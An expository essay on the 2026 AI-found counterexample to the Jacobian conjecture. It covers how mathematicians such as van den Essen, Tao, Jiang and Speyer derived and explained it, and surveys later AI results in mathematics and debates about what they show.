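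The rest of the determinant is now a polynomial in u alone, of degree at most six. Setting the coefficient of u⁶ to zero makes the leading coefficient of p equal to λ, and setting the coefficient of u to zero gives the other coefficient of p in terms of λ. To find λ, van den Essen used the fact that a constant has the same value at u = 0 as at u = 1. This gives

9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0,

which is (3λ + 2)² = 0, so λ = −2/3. The finished map is

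F₁ = u³z − (2/9)y²u(3u + 1)

F₂ = xu²z + (1/9)y(9u² − 6u − 2)

F₃ = x + x²y + x³z

with u = 1 − (2/3)xy, and its determinant is −1/9 everywhere. To get it from Alpöge's map, one replaces x, y and z with x/2, −4y/3 and −8z, and then multiplies the first coordinate by −1/8 and the second by −1/12.

The calculation fills a few pages and needs little beyond derivatives, determinants and algebra. Mathematicians have done far longer calculations by hand on much less famous problems, so it seems unlikely that this one was too tedious for people.

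It is harder to judge whether somebody could have taken this route before July 2026. Van den Essen got his first step from Alpöge's answer, through Maubach's remark about it. He also admits that he added the term x³z because he first thought it too much to hope that x + x²y could belong to a counterexample in three variables. He later noticed that replacing y with y − xz in his finished map turns the third coordinate back into x + x²y. The polynomial he had passed over works after all, so an expert's sense of where to look was unreliable even after the announcement.

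Making the simplest choice also works better when one knows that there is something to find. Van den Essen could have chosen a more complicated u, or allowed p and q higher degrees. If one of his choices had been wrong, he would have had equations with no solution and no indication of whether to change the choice or abandon the approach. The last step also involved some luck. Six coefficients have to be zero for the last part of the determinant to be constant. He imposed three conditions to fix his three unknowns, and the rest then held as well. One can check this by calculation, but the calculation doesn't show why it happens, and nobody starting from scratch would have had much reason to expect it.

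Some of the field's standard tools led researchers away from Alpöge's map. Because the whole conjecture reduces to degree three, cubic maps were a natural place to look. SonOfLilit advises against such reductions in their notes, because lowering the degree adds variables, sometimes many. De Bondt's cubic counterexample has 90 variables, while Alpöge's map has three variables and 16 terms.

Van den Essen's paper is good evidence that people could have found the map decades ago, but much weaker evidence that they were about to. He knew the subject as well as anyone and had worked on it for 41 years, yet he tried this family of maps only after seeing that it contained a counterexample. The hard part was probably choosing a small enough family and continuing to search it with no sign that it contained one. Without the prompt and the transcript, nobody can tell how much of that work Fable did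 and how much Alpöge did.

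## How mathematicians explained the counterexample

Akhil Mathew, the Chicago mathematician who had asked Alpöge about the conjecture, told Roytburg that current AI models give mathematicians the "how" without the "why". Anyone can check that the map is correct, he said, but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Roytburg's article went further, describing AI as "reaching places where the human mind can't follow".

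Mathew's complaint was a fair criticism of Alpöge's post, which does not explain why hundreds of coefficients in the determinant should cancel. *Fortune* published the complaint at midday in New York on 21 July, but Andy Jiang had already posted a geometric explanation the day before. Less than five hours after the article appeared, the Fields medalist Terence Tao published a "digestion" of the counterexample that uses very little algebraic geometry.

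### Factoring cubics

Tao's account starts from the multiplication of polynomials, as did the derivation that OpenAI's Codex produced the same week. Take a linear polynomial L = as + bt and a quadratic polynomial Q = cs² + dst + et². (Tao calls the two variables z and w, but z is already a coordinate of Alpöge's map.) Their product is the cubic

LQ = ac·s³ + (ad + bc)·s²t + (ae + bd)·st² + be·t³.

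Multiplication therefore turns the five numbers a, b, c, d and e into four coefficients. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be L, so three different pairs give the same cubic.

In fact far more than three pairs do, because doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged. Tao removes this freedom with the resultant, an expression in the coefficients of two polynomials that is zero exactly when they share a root. For L and Q it is

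a²e − abd + b²c,

which is the value of Q at s = −b and t = a, where L is zero. Multiplying L by a number k and dividing Q by k multiplies the resultant by k. If the resultant isn't zero, exactly one choice of k makes it equal to 1. Tao requires it to be 1, which leaves one pair for each way of splitting the cubic.

The same requirement makes the map locally invertible. Since the resultant isn't zero, the root of L differs from both roots of Q. A slight change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so one stays close to the old root of L and the other two stay close to the old roots of Q. The old pair therefore determines which factor of the new cubic belongs to L, and the resultant fixes the scale. The two roots of Q may coincide, because recovering L and Q doesn't require telling them apart.

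The result is a map that is locally invertible everywhere but three-to-one. It isn't a counterexample yet, because the Jacobian conjecture is about maps of ordinary space, where each coordinate can take any value regardless of the others. Such maps are common on other spaces. For example, squaring is locally invertible everywhere but two-to-one on the complex numbers without 0. The pairs with resultant 1 form a curved four-dimensional space inside five-dimensional space, and no polynomial change of coordinates turns it into ordinary four-dimensional space.

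### A slice that is ordinary space

Tao gets around this by keeping only the cubics whose s²t coefficient is 1. Their other three coefficients are free, so these cubics do form an ordinary three-dimensional space. The pairs that produce them satisfy two equations:

a²e − abd + b²c = 1

ad + bc = 1.

The map from these pairs to the cubics is still locally invertible, and a typical cubic of this kind can still be split in three different ways. Tao only had to show that three independent coordinates describe the pairs.

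If a is not zero, one can choose b and c freely. The two equations then give d = (1 − bc)/a and, after a division by a², e. If a is zero, these divisions are impossible, but the equations reduce to b²c = 1 and bc = 1. Dividing the first by the second gives b = 1, so c = 1, while d and e can take any value. For every value of a, including zero, two of the other variables are therefore free, and the solutions correspond to the points of a plane.

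Tao calls this last step a "key miracle" because a cubic and a quadratic equation in two unknowns can have up to six common solutions. If these two had more than one, there would be several separate planes at a = 0 and the space would not be ordinary.

The planes also have to join up smoothly as a approaches zero. Because b is 1 when a is zero, one can write b = 1 + ay, where y is a new coordinate. The two equations then force c to be 1 − (3/2)ay plus some multiple of a², and that multiple supplies the third coordinate. If one renames a as x and scales the third coordinate to match Alpöge's z, the pairs are

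a = x

b = 1 + xy

c = 1 − (3/2)xy − (1/2)x²z

d = (1/2)(y + 3xy² + xz + x²yz)

e = (1 + xy)²z + y²(4 + 3xy).

All the divisions have disappeared. Every choice of x, y and z gives a pair that satisfies both equations, and x, y and z are in turn polynomials in a, b, c, d and e. For example, y is 2bd − ae. The pairs are therefore ordinary three-dimensional space in different coordinates, and the free coefficients of the cubic, two of them doubled, are Alpöge's map:

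A = be, B = 2(ae + bd), C = 2ac.

Written this way, the map is much less strange. It is locally invertible everywhere, so its determinant is never zero and must be constant. The short calculation at the origin is therefore enough to show that the determinant is −2 everywhere, without expanding it to check that the coefficients cancel.

The "fake coordinate" that Stefan Maubach noticed also has a simple origin. C factors because the leading coefficient of a product is the product of the leading coefficients, and A, at the other end of the cubic, factors for the same reason. The map's scaling symmetry comes from replacing s with s/2 and multiplying Q by 4, which changes neither the resultant nor the s²t coefficient. The two quantities Long introduced to shorten the calculation of the determinant are b and 2c.

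### The three colliding points

Alpöge's three points all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). With A = −1/4 and B = C = 0, the cubic is

s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2).

Putting each point into the formulas for a, b, c, d and e gives the pair it stands for:

| Point | L | Q |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | (s − t/2)(s + t/2) |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | t(s + t/2) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −(s + t/2) | −t(s − t/2) |

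The last row has minus signs because of the resultant. Without them the resultant would be −1, and multiplying both L and Q by −1 changes it to 1 without changing their product. There is no fourth point because the cubic has no fourth factor. This is close to the explanation Mathew wanted, that three points collide because a cubic has three factors and each point corresponds to a different one.

Some targets have fewer than three preimages, and these show how the map gets past the conjecture's condition. For any nonzero number k, the preimages of (−k², 0, 0) are

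(0, 0, −k²), (1/(2k), −3k, 26k²) and (−1/(2k), 3k, 26k²),

and k = 1/2 gives Alpöge's points. The matching cubic is t(s − kt)(s + kt). As k shrinks to zero, the target approaches the origin and two of the factors become equal. Under squaring, two such preimages meet at 0, where the derivative is zero. Under Alpöge's map they never meet. When k is 1/1000, their x coordinates are 500 and −500, and in the limit both have gone to infinity, so that the origin is the only point that goes to the origin.

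Gao calls this escape to infinity "a loophole the Jacobian hypothesis never excluded". Ludwig Kraus failed to rule out the same case in 1884.

Some targets, such as (1/27, 2/3, 2), have no preimage. The cubic for that point is the cube of s + t/3, so L and Q would have to share a root, which would make their resultant zero.

### Jiang's version

Jiang's explanation, posted on X on 20 July, describes the same construction using roots instead of coefficients. Remy van Dobben de Bruyn sets it out in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*. The root of L is a point on the projective line, which is the complex numbers plus a point at infinity. Q has an unordered pair of roots, and the cubic has an unordered triple. The map combines the point and the pair into a triple, which does not show which of its three points was the root of L.

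Two removals turn this into a counterexample. The first removes every case in which the lone point also belongs to the pair, which has the same effect as requiring a nonzero resultant. The second removes a plane from the space of triples, along with everything the map sends to that plane, which has the same effect as fixing a coefficient of the cubic. The map is then clearly locally invertible and typically three-to-one, and what remains of the space of triples is clearly ordinary space. The hard part is again to show that what remains of the map's domain is ordinary space too. Van Dobben de Bruyn mentions "a lot of online activity" about that question, including posts by Daniel Litt and David Speyer on 20 July and by Jake Levinson on 22 July.

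### Tangent lines and Gallagher's family

Mathematicians found more counterexamples while others were still explaining Alpöge's map. On 20 July Gallagher gave a construction that produces, for every whole number n ≥ 3, a counterexample in three variables under which a typical point has n preimages. Migus (2026), in *Generic degrees of real polynomial Keller maps with non-dense image*, credits another manuscript with a second family that covers the same values of n by a different method.

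On 23 July Speyer published a geometric explanation that covers both Alpöge's map and Gallagher's. It builds on the familiar fact that two tangent lines to a parabola pass through any point outside it. The map that takes a tangent line and a position along it to the point at that position is therefore two-to-one outside the parabola. Other curves have more tangent lines through a typical point, at least over the complex numbers.

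For Alpöge's map, as Gao works it out, the curve consists of the points (4r − 3r², r² − r³), where r is any number, and its tangent line at r runs in the direction (2, r). Moving a distance g along that line, measured in multiples of (2, r), leads to the point

(4r − 3r² + 2g, r² − r³ + gr).

Three tangent lines pass through a typical point, so this map from (g, r) to the plane is three-to-one. Its Jacobian determinant is 2g, which is zero exactly on the curve, where two of the tangent lines merge.

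A third variable makes it possible to cancel the unwanted factor of g in the determinant. Let u = 1 + xy, g = 2 − 3xy − x²z, r = gu and C = gx. Dividing the first coordinate of the point in the plane by C gives B, and dividing the second by C² gives A. The changes of variable multiply the original determinant, 2g, by x³, g and g, giving 2g³x³. The two divisions then multiply it by 1/C³, or 1/(g³x³), leaving 2. Listing the coordinates in Alpöge's order changes the sign, so the determinant is −2.

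The divisions must also leave polynomials, and this puts a few conditions on the curve, which is why not just any curve will do.

Tao's three factors and Speyer's three tangent lines are the same three things. If one puts s = −r and t = C in Tao's cubic, it becomes, apart from an overall factor,

r³ − 2r² + BCr − 2AC² = 0,

and the roots of this equation belong to the tangent lines through the point (BC, AC²). The target (1/27, 2/3, 2), which Alpöge's map misses, corresponds to the sharp tip of the curve, where all three tangent lines merge.

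Speyer's picture makes it fairly easy to produce new counterexamples. The curve (2r − 4r³, r²/2 − (3/2)r⁴), for instance, has four tangent lines through a typical point. With u = 1 + xy as before and g = 1 − (4/3)xy + x²z, the same steps give

A = (u + u²/2 − (3/2)g²u⁴)/x²

B = (2 + 2u − 4g²u³)/x

C = gx.

The divisions leave polynomials, and the Jacobian determinant is 2 everywhere. The map sends both (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, −2) to (0, 0, 1). This is quick to check, since u is 1 at both points and g is 1 at one and −1 at the other.

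Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. Alpöge's formula alone doesn't meet that standard, because readers can't tell from it which coefficients they could change. With Speyer's picture, a person can choose a curve, solve a few equations and write down a different counterexample.

### What other mathematicians built on the explanations

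The four-to-one map above, restricted to real points, misses a whole region of space. Its tangent lines correspond to the roots of r⁴ − r² + BCr − 2AC² = 0. At the target (−1, 0, 1) this equation becomes r⁴ − r² + 2 = 0, which has no real roots, and neither do the equations for targets close enough to that one. Alpöge's map can't miss a region in this way, because its equation is a cubic, and a cubic with real coefficients always has a real root.

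Migus asked how many complex preimages a typical point must have if a real map with constant nonzero determinant misses a whole region. Non-real preimages come in pairs, so the number must be even, and a 1973 result by Campbell rules out two. The smallest possible number is therefore four. In two variables it would have to be at least six, and no such maps exist if the two-variable Jacobian conjecture is true.

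Campbell's result also means that the most obvious attempt to adapt Tao's construction to two variables had to fail. Multiplying two linear factors, as + bt and ct + ds, gives a quadratic that splits in two ways, which would lead to a two-to-one map. But multiplying the first factor by k and dividing the second by k doesn't change their resultant, so fixing its value no longer removes the rescaling. The explanations have so far given no counterexample in the plane.

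They did help in another setting, arithmetic modulo 2, where Alpöge's formula gives no counterexample. There 2 counts as 0, so the determinant −2 is also 0 and the map fails the conjecture's condition. The plain conjecture is false there anyway, because x + x² has derivative 1 and sends both 0 and 1 to 0. The "separable" version excludes such examples by requiring, roughly, that the number of preimages of a typical point is not a multiple of 2.

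*An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture* (July 2026) disproves that version too, in three or more variables. It returns to the factoring of cubics, with the same two conditions on L and Q, and obtains a three-to-one map with determinant 1. Signs make no difference modulo 2, so the two conditions are simpler than before, and together they give b = 1 + a²e. Tao's coordinates contain halves, which are undefined modulo 2, but his idea doesn't depend on them.

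*Graded Keller maps and the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), also from July, starts instead from scaling symmetries like the one in Alpöge's map. For maps of a certain form with such a symmetry, it reduces constructing a counterexample to solving a single equation.

At the end of July, Gao extended the tangent-line construction to more variables by replacing the curve with a higher-dimensional surface and attaching a line to each of its points. Gao then cancelled the unwanted factors in the determinant much as before. The method may not give a counterexample for every choice of surface and lines, because some of the equations may have no solution. Gao solved them for two maps in four variables, under which a typical point has five and ten preimages respectively, and for two maps in five variables, under which it has six and twelve.

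Gao tells new maps from padded ones by studying the exceptional targets, which have an unusual number of preimages or none. Gao uses these targets because a change of coordinates can move them but cannot change how many preimages they have. One of the five-variable maps turned out to be a padded four-variable map, though the four-variable map is also new.

### Why the slice works

Tao acknowledged a gap in his account. Fixing the s²t coefficient of the cubic is only one way to cut a three-dimensional slice out of the four-dimensional space of cubics. Apart from changes of variables, three kinds of slice avoid the zero cubic. The first fixes the s²t coefficient at 1, the second fixes the s³ coefficient, and the third requires the s²t and st² coefficients to add up to 1. Tao found that only the first leads to ordinary space. He could verify this with coordinates but had no "completely satisfactory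 geometric explanation".

Counting points modulo a prime p shows why the other two kinds of slice fail. Each coordinate has p possible values, so ordinary three-dimensional space has p³ points. There are also p³ of Tao's pairs. When a is nonzero, it has p − 1 possible values and b and c are free, which gives (p − 1)p² pairs. When a is zero, b and c must both be 1 while d and e are free, which adds p² pairs and brings the total to p³. Fixing the s³ coefficient instead requires ac = 1, so a can't be zero and only p³ − p² pairs are left. The remaining kind of slice has p³ − p pairs.

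Having the right number of points doesn't prove that a space is ordinary. Van Dobben de Bruyn supplied the missing proof in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, which appeared in August and grew out of blog posts and a preprint from 22 to 24 July. The proof uses Jiang's picture of a lone point and a pair. For each position of the lone point, the possible pairs form a plane, and each of the two removals normally takes a line out of that plane. If the two lines are different at every position, the count is p³ − p. Each position where they coincide adds p, so the total is p³ only if they coincide at exactly one position. A more abstract version of this count shows that this condition is necessary for the space to be ordinary.

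Surprisingly, the theorem shows that the condition is also sufficient. Van Dobben de Bruyn proves this for a class of spaces that includes far more than triples of points, in every dimension from two upwards. The proof reduces the higher-dimensional cases to surfaces, then uses a series of standard modifications to turn each surface into a recognisable one, without choosing coordinates like Tao's.

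For cubics, the condition has a geometric meaning. Perfect cubes such as (s + t)³, whose three roots coincide, form a curve in the space of triples. The two lines coincide exactly where the removed plane is tangent to this curve. A plane meets the curve three times, and a point of tangency counts as at least two of those, so the plane can't be tangent at two different points. Fixing the s²t coefficient corresponds to a plane that is tangent to the curve at one point and crosses it at another. The plane for the s³ coefficient meets the curve three times at a single point, and the removal then takes out a whole plane of pairs when it should take out only a line. The plane for the remaining kind of slice crosses the curve at three different points and is never tangent to it.

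Tao's "miracle" is therefore an instance of a general theorem. Van Dobben de Bruyn also notes that many online explanations did not address why other planes fail, and that some showed only that a suitable plane exists. Those explanations were enough to account for Alpöge's example but left open whether the choice of plane mattered.

### What AI contributed to the explanations

AI also contributed to Jiang's explanation, the earliest geometric one. Jiang's post begins with the word "GPT", so the model was presumably one of OpenAI's. Codex's derivation, from the same few days, also included an explanation. "How" without "why" therefore describes what Alpöge chose to publish better than it describes what these models could do in July 2026. Jiang's own contribution to the explanation is as unclear as Alpöge's to the map, because a finished explanation does not show which questions led to it.

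Tao's use of AI is better documented because he published his conversation with ChatGPT, according to the Substack essay *Brute intelligence*. His post links to the earlier geometric explanation, so he did not have to discover the construction. He tried to explain it with as few unexplained coincidences as possible, dealing one at a time with the three things a counterexample needs (local invertibility, a collision and an ordinary space). He also said which step he still couldn't explain.

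Gao used AI more heavily. Gao supplied the main idea, and Fable helped with the proofs and the writing. Codex later helped review the mathematics, verify the formulas exactly and revise the paper, including the results that distinguish the new maps from the old ones.

Van Dobben de Bruyn used no AI for the paper or for the posts and preprint that preceded it, and he thanks Charles Newton for finding a mistake in an earlier version. This is a small sample, but a person explained the last unexplained coincidence, about a month after AI had produced both the map and a first explanation of it. This doesn't show that a model couldn't have proved the same theorem, since nobody seems to have reported trying to prove it with one.

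People understood the counterexample within two days, and the tools they needed, such as factoring, resultants and tangent lines, were all available to Kraus in 1884. *Fortune*'s remark about places where the human mind can't follow therefore does not fit this result, though it may fit some of the longer AI proofs that came later.

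## Counterexamples, proofs and the pace of AI results

A single counterexample disproves a claim about all polynomial maps, but a proof has to cover every map. Alpöge's formula was a counterexample, and in July 2026 several mathematicians concluded that it gave little evidence about whether AI could prove such claims. Some of their remarks described the AI systems of that month, while others were forecasts or sounded like forecasts, and events over the next four months tested both.

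### The argument that the disproof was a narrow feat

Andrew Blumberg, a Columbia mathematician, works on a project that tests AI on research mathematics. The Week reports that he told Mashable the result hadn't changed his view of AI's abilities, because it was exactly the kind of thing he expected AI to manage. He added that it "tells us essentially nothing". According to The Next Web, he reasons that a counterexample settles a question but doesn't teach people why something is true, the way a proof does.

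Kevin Buzzard was far more enthusiastic about the result, but he told Roytburg that AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof. Such a proof takes hundreds of steps, and language models often bridge gaps with plausible filler. Unlike a model, a human colleague who did that would lose their reputation.

Simple arithmetic supports his worry. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 300 steps of a long proof right only about 5% of the time. A proof assistant improves these odds by rejecting wrong steps so that the model can try again. With one retry per step, under the same assumptions, the chance rises to 97%. Roytburg remarked that if this bottleneck were ever overcome, Buzzard's own work on Lean would be the cause.

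Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who follows AI's progress in mathematics closely, posted that he could not stop laughing and called the result incredible. He expected many more such results, but he doubted that this one would generate new mathematics. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers said this was the first time AI had solved a problem outside his own field that he already knew of. He called the result amazing, but he didn't think that a counterexample, which is not a grand theory, meant the end of mathematics.

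In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) generalized these doubts. The essay divides AI's mathematical results into counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove, and new applications of existing techniques that experts didn't know or hadn't thought to use. It calls both "relatively low-hanging fruit" because none required an extensive new theory.

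### The results in order

The main public results from 2025 to November 2026 were a mixture of proofs and counterexamples.

| Date | Result | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Proofs, for problems with known solutions |
| May 2026 | Erdős unit distance conjecture | Infinite family of counterexamples, with a proof that they work |
| 10 July | Cycle double cover conjecture | Proof |
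| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture | One counterexample |
| 23 July | Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture | Counterexample |
| 30 July | Maxwell's conjecture | Counterexample |
| 1 August | OpenAI's ten problems | Proofs and disproofs |
| 6 October | OpenAI's release on 372 problems | 78 counterexamples, the rest mostly general proofs |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Proof |

The Olympiad is a competition for school students, and a good result there shows skill at hard problems that somebody has already solved. Early in 2026 it was still a reasonable measure of the best models. Asked in Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* for the hardest problem AI could solve, Litt said that Olympiad gold was a good baseline for what to expect, though AI had also solved a few open problems. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported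 that some AI results were on a par with work in professional journals, but that none was a "world-beating breakthrough".

### The unit distance conjecture

OpenAI's result in May changed that assessment. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among n points in the plane. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called this arguably the best-known problem in discrete geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

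A square grid gives many equal distances. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, a point well inside the grid has twelve others at distance exactly 1. Four lie along its row and column, and the other eight come from 3² + 4² = 5². A grid of n points therefore has about 6n pairs at distance 1. With a spacing of 1/65, the twelve points become 36, because 65² can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways than 5² can, and the grid has about 18n pairs. If the spacing is chosen well for each n, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n, but more slowly than n to the power 1.01 or any other fixed power above 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

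OpenAI's model disproved this with an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows like n raised to a fixed power greater than 1. The conjecture is about a rate of growth, so no single arrangement could have disproved it, however large. The disproof required showing that this growth holds across the whole family, and the proof used algebraic number theory, which few people working on the problem had reason to consult.

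Blumberg contrasted the Jacobian counterexample with the unit distance result, which he said mathematicians could unpack and build on. Both are disproofs, which complicates his argument. He cared about whether a result contains ideas that people can use elsewhere, and a counterexample can contain such ideas. The essay on Schneier on Security has a similar overlap, because its main example of a new use of known techniques, the unit distance disproof, is also a counterexample.

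A more useful question is how much reasoning it takes to show that an answer is correct. One calculation is enough for Alpöge's map, but the unit distance family needs a proof about infinitely many arrangements, and that proof could contain the kind of plausible filler that worried Buzzard. The two results are therefore evidence of different abilities, even though both disproved a famous conjecture.

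### A proof nine days earlier

On 10 July a model produced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which was about fifty years old. A graph is a set of points joined by lines called edges. The conjecture is that any graph has a collection of closed loops such that every edge lies on exactly two of them, unless the graph has an edge whose removal would cut one part off from another. A cube is an easy case, because the loops can be the outlines of its six faces, and each of its twelve edges borders two faces. Outlines of regions also work for any graph without such an edge that can be drawn on a sphere without crossings, but most graphs can't be drawn that way. Checking examples one by one could not prove the conjecture, because there are infinitely many graphs.

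*The month AI conquered math* (Alberto, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had already released to the public, produced a proof after one hour. It had been prompted to spend at least eight hours on the problem before considering giving up.

The claim that AI could find counterexamples but not prove general theorems was therefore already wrong when Alpöge posted his map. Neither Blumberg nor Buzzard made quite that claim. The limit Buzzard described applied to long and delicate proofs, and a proof that a model finds in an hour may be neither long nor delicate. But accounts that treated the Jacobian disproof as typical of what AI could do left out a proof from the previous week.

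July's headlines may have made AI look more specialised in counterexamples than it was. On 23 July Dmitry Rybin announced on X that the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, a thirty-year-old claim about routing goods through a network when no shipment may be split, was false. A week later Philip Marathon announced that Maxwell's conjecture was also false. That conjecture, from 1873, is about how many points of balance the electric field of a given number of charges can have. Together with Alpöge's post, that made three famous conjectures disproved within eleven days. Counterexamples are often short, so they suit posts on X better than proofs do.

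### OpenAI's ten problems

On 1 August OpenAI published results on ten open problems, obtained with an internal version of Astra, its next major model. The tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for its public model. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that people then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts.

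One of the ten results shows what a proof must do that an example can't. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes Ehrhart's volume conjecture as a question about how large a convex shape, one with no dents or holes, can be under two conditions. The shape's balance point must have whole-number coordinates, and no other point with whole-number coordinates may lie inside it. In the plane, the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) meets these conditions, with its balance point at (0, 0) and an area of 9/2. This example shows that the maximum is at least 9/2. Proving that it is no more than 9/2 requires ruling out every larger shape that meets the conditions, including shapes nobody has thought of. Astra found the maximum in every dimension.

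Another result was a new upper limit on how densely equal spheres can fill space in high dimensions. It improved a general bound that had stood since 1978, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* (2026). This too is a proof about every possible arrangement, because a single packing can show that a density is achievable but cannot rule out a denser one.

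Other results in the set do consist of examples. One is about colouring the lines between points so that no triangle has all three sides the same colour. With two colours, this is possible for five points, by colouring the sides of a pentagon red and its diagonals blue, but impossible for six. Astra showed that as the number of colours k grows, the largest possible number of points grows faster than 2ᵏ, 10ᵏ or any other fixed number to the power k. As with the unit distance problem, showing this required an infinite family of constructions and a proof that they work.

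Astra also proved that a non-sofic group exists. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if reshufflings of finite sets can imitate it as closely as one likes. One example disproves the claim that every group is sofic, but one cannot check it by putting numbers into a formula, because one has to show that every attempt at a close imitation fails. Whether to call the result a counterexample or a proof is mostly a matter of wording, since disproving "all groups are sofic" is the same as proving "some group is not sofic". Slashdot also lists a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns how much information about a group survives in an algebra built from it.

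Within two weeks of Alpöge's post, a model had proved general statements and found examples that only a proof could justify. No model had yet passed Buzzard's 150-page test or solved the most famous problems. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success, apparently including some of the Millennium problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

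### How often the models failed

A list of solved problems doesn't show how many others a model tried and failed to solve. In August there was little evidence on this. The reporter who wrote the *Understanding AI* article guessed in a comment there that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried.

Some tests avoid the problem by choosing the questions beforehand. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) gave several AI systems ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' research and published referee reports on the answers. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, keeps a list of unsolved problems called *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. At the time of the reporter's comment, AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 problems on the list, mostly less interesting ones.

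These low success rates were compatible with the impressive results of July and August. A model that can attempt thousands of problems cheaply can fail at nineteen out of twenty and still solve more open problems in a month than most mathematicians do in a career. But at that rate, it will probably fail a mathematician who wants help with one particular problem.

### The release of October

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. The rate for full solutions alone is about 6%, slightly above the top of the reporter's range in August, but that range was for an older model and a different set of problems.

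Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs. OpenAI obtained almost all of the results from a single AI agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues put the average effort at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result.

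The release also contained a longer proof than the one Buzzard had described, about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. Earlier mathematicians had shown that their real parts lie between 0 and 1, but could exclude only a sliver at each edge of that range, which narrows as the imaginary part grows. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zero has real part above 7/8. By symmetry, no nontrivial zero has real part below 1/8, so the proof excludes a quarter of the range.

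This theorem has a complete proof in Lean, which someone outside OpenAI has also checked. That answers Buzzard better than length alone would, because a model could fill 199 pages with plausible nonsense. Such nonsense would not pass Lean's check, whether the model used Lean while it worked or only afterwards. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library, so a reader can easily confirm that Lean checked the right theorem. The result was exceptional even within the release, and OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure. Still, it appeared eleven weeks after *Fortune* published Buzzard's remark.

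Another paper in the release settles whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Settling this required either a procedure that works for every equation or a proof that no such procedure exists, so a counterexample like Alpöge's could not have been enough. The 62-page proof relies on two other new theorems from the same release. Some of the results therefore build on one another, much as in a human research programme, so a mistake in one paper could undermine several others.

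In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens says he had thought of the zeta result as "complete science fiction". In the same collection, Roman Sauer says he recognised a trick of his own, from a paper with Sabine Braun, in two of the solutions by OpenAI's model. The trick is to replace a curved space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. Sauer writes that the two problems "could not be farther apart".

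Sauer's example fits the second category in the Schneier on Security essay almost perfectly, since the model applied a known technique where no expert had thought to use it. Yet Sauer, who invented the technique, was stunned by the solutions and called them "deeply creative". The zeta paper fits the category at least partly. It proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes by filtering out other numbers, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

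The category was accurate, but it indicates less about difficulty than the phrase "low-hanging fruit" suggests. Most human proofs also apply known techniques in new combinations. The category includes both a contest trick and the strongest result on the zeta function in over a century, so it is no guide to how hard the next problem will be for AI.

### djbinder's count

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2 December 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, then counts how many have been resolved and by what means. This is more systematic than listing striking results, which is a poor way to settle whether AI specialises in counterexamples because people choose what to list.

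Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

djbinder compared counterexamples with proofs among the top 300 problems and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. If there were 60 AI results in the group, for instance, that would be a gap of only three results, which could easily be due to chance. The figures therefore don't show that AI is worse than people at finding counterexamples, but they are strong evidence against the idea that it can do little else. If that were true, counterexamples would make up nearly all of its results. The October release, where the share was 21%, also supports this conclusion, though it is not fully independent evidence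 because some of its results are presumably in djbinder's count as well.

The share of counterexamples also depends on how many of the conjectures are false. If a quarter of famous conjectures are false, a perfect mathematician who settled all of them would disprove a quarter of them. Comparing AI with people on problems from the same ranking only partly controls for this. People worked on these problems for decades before AI systems tried them, so those still open may have included a different proportion of false conjectures.

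Ranking problems by mentions measures how much mathematicians write about them, which is only loosely related to how deep or difficult they are. The Riemann hypothesis is mentioned often partly because many papers assume it to prove other results. A problem central to a small field gets few mentions because few people write papers in that field. Older problems have had more time to become standard references, and problems with memorable names are easier to search for. Much research consists of questions that have no name, such as whether a certain definition is the right one, and a count of mentions can't include them.

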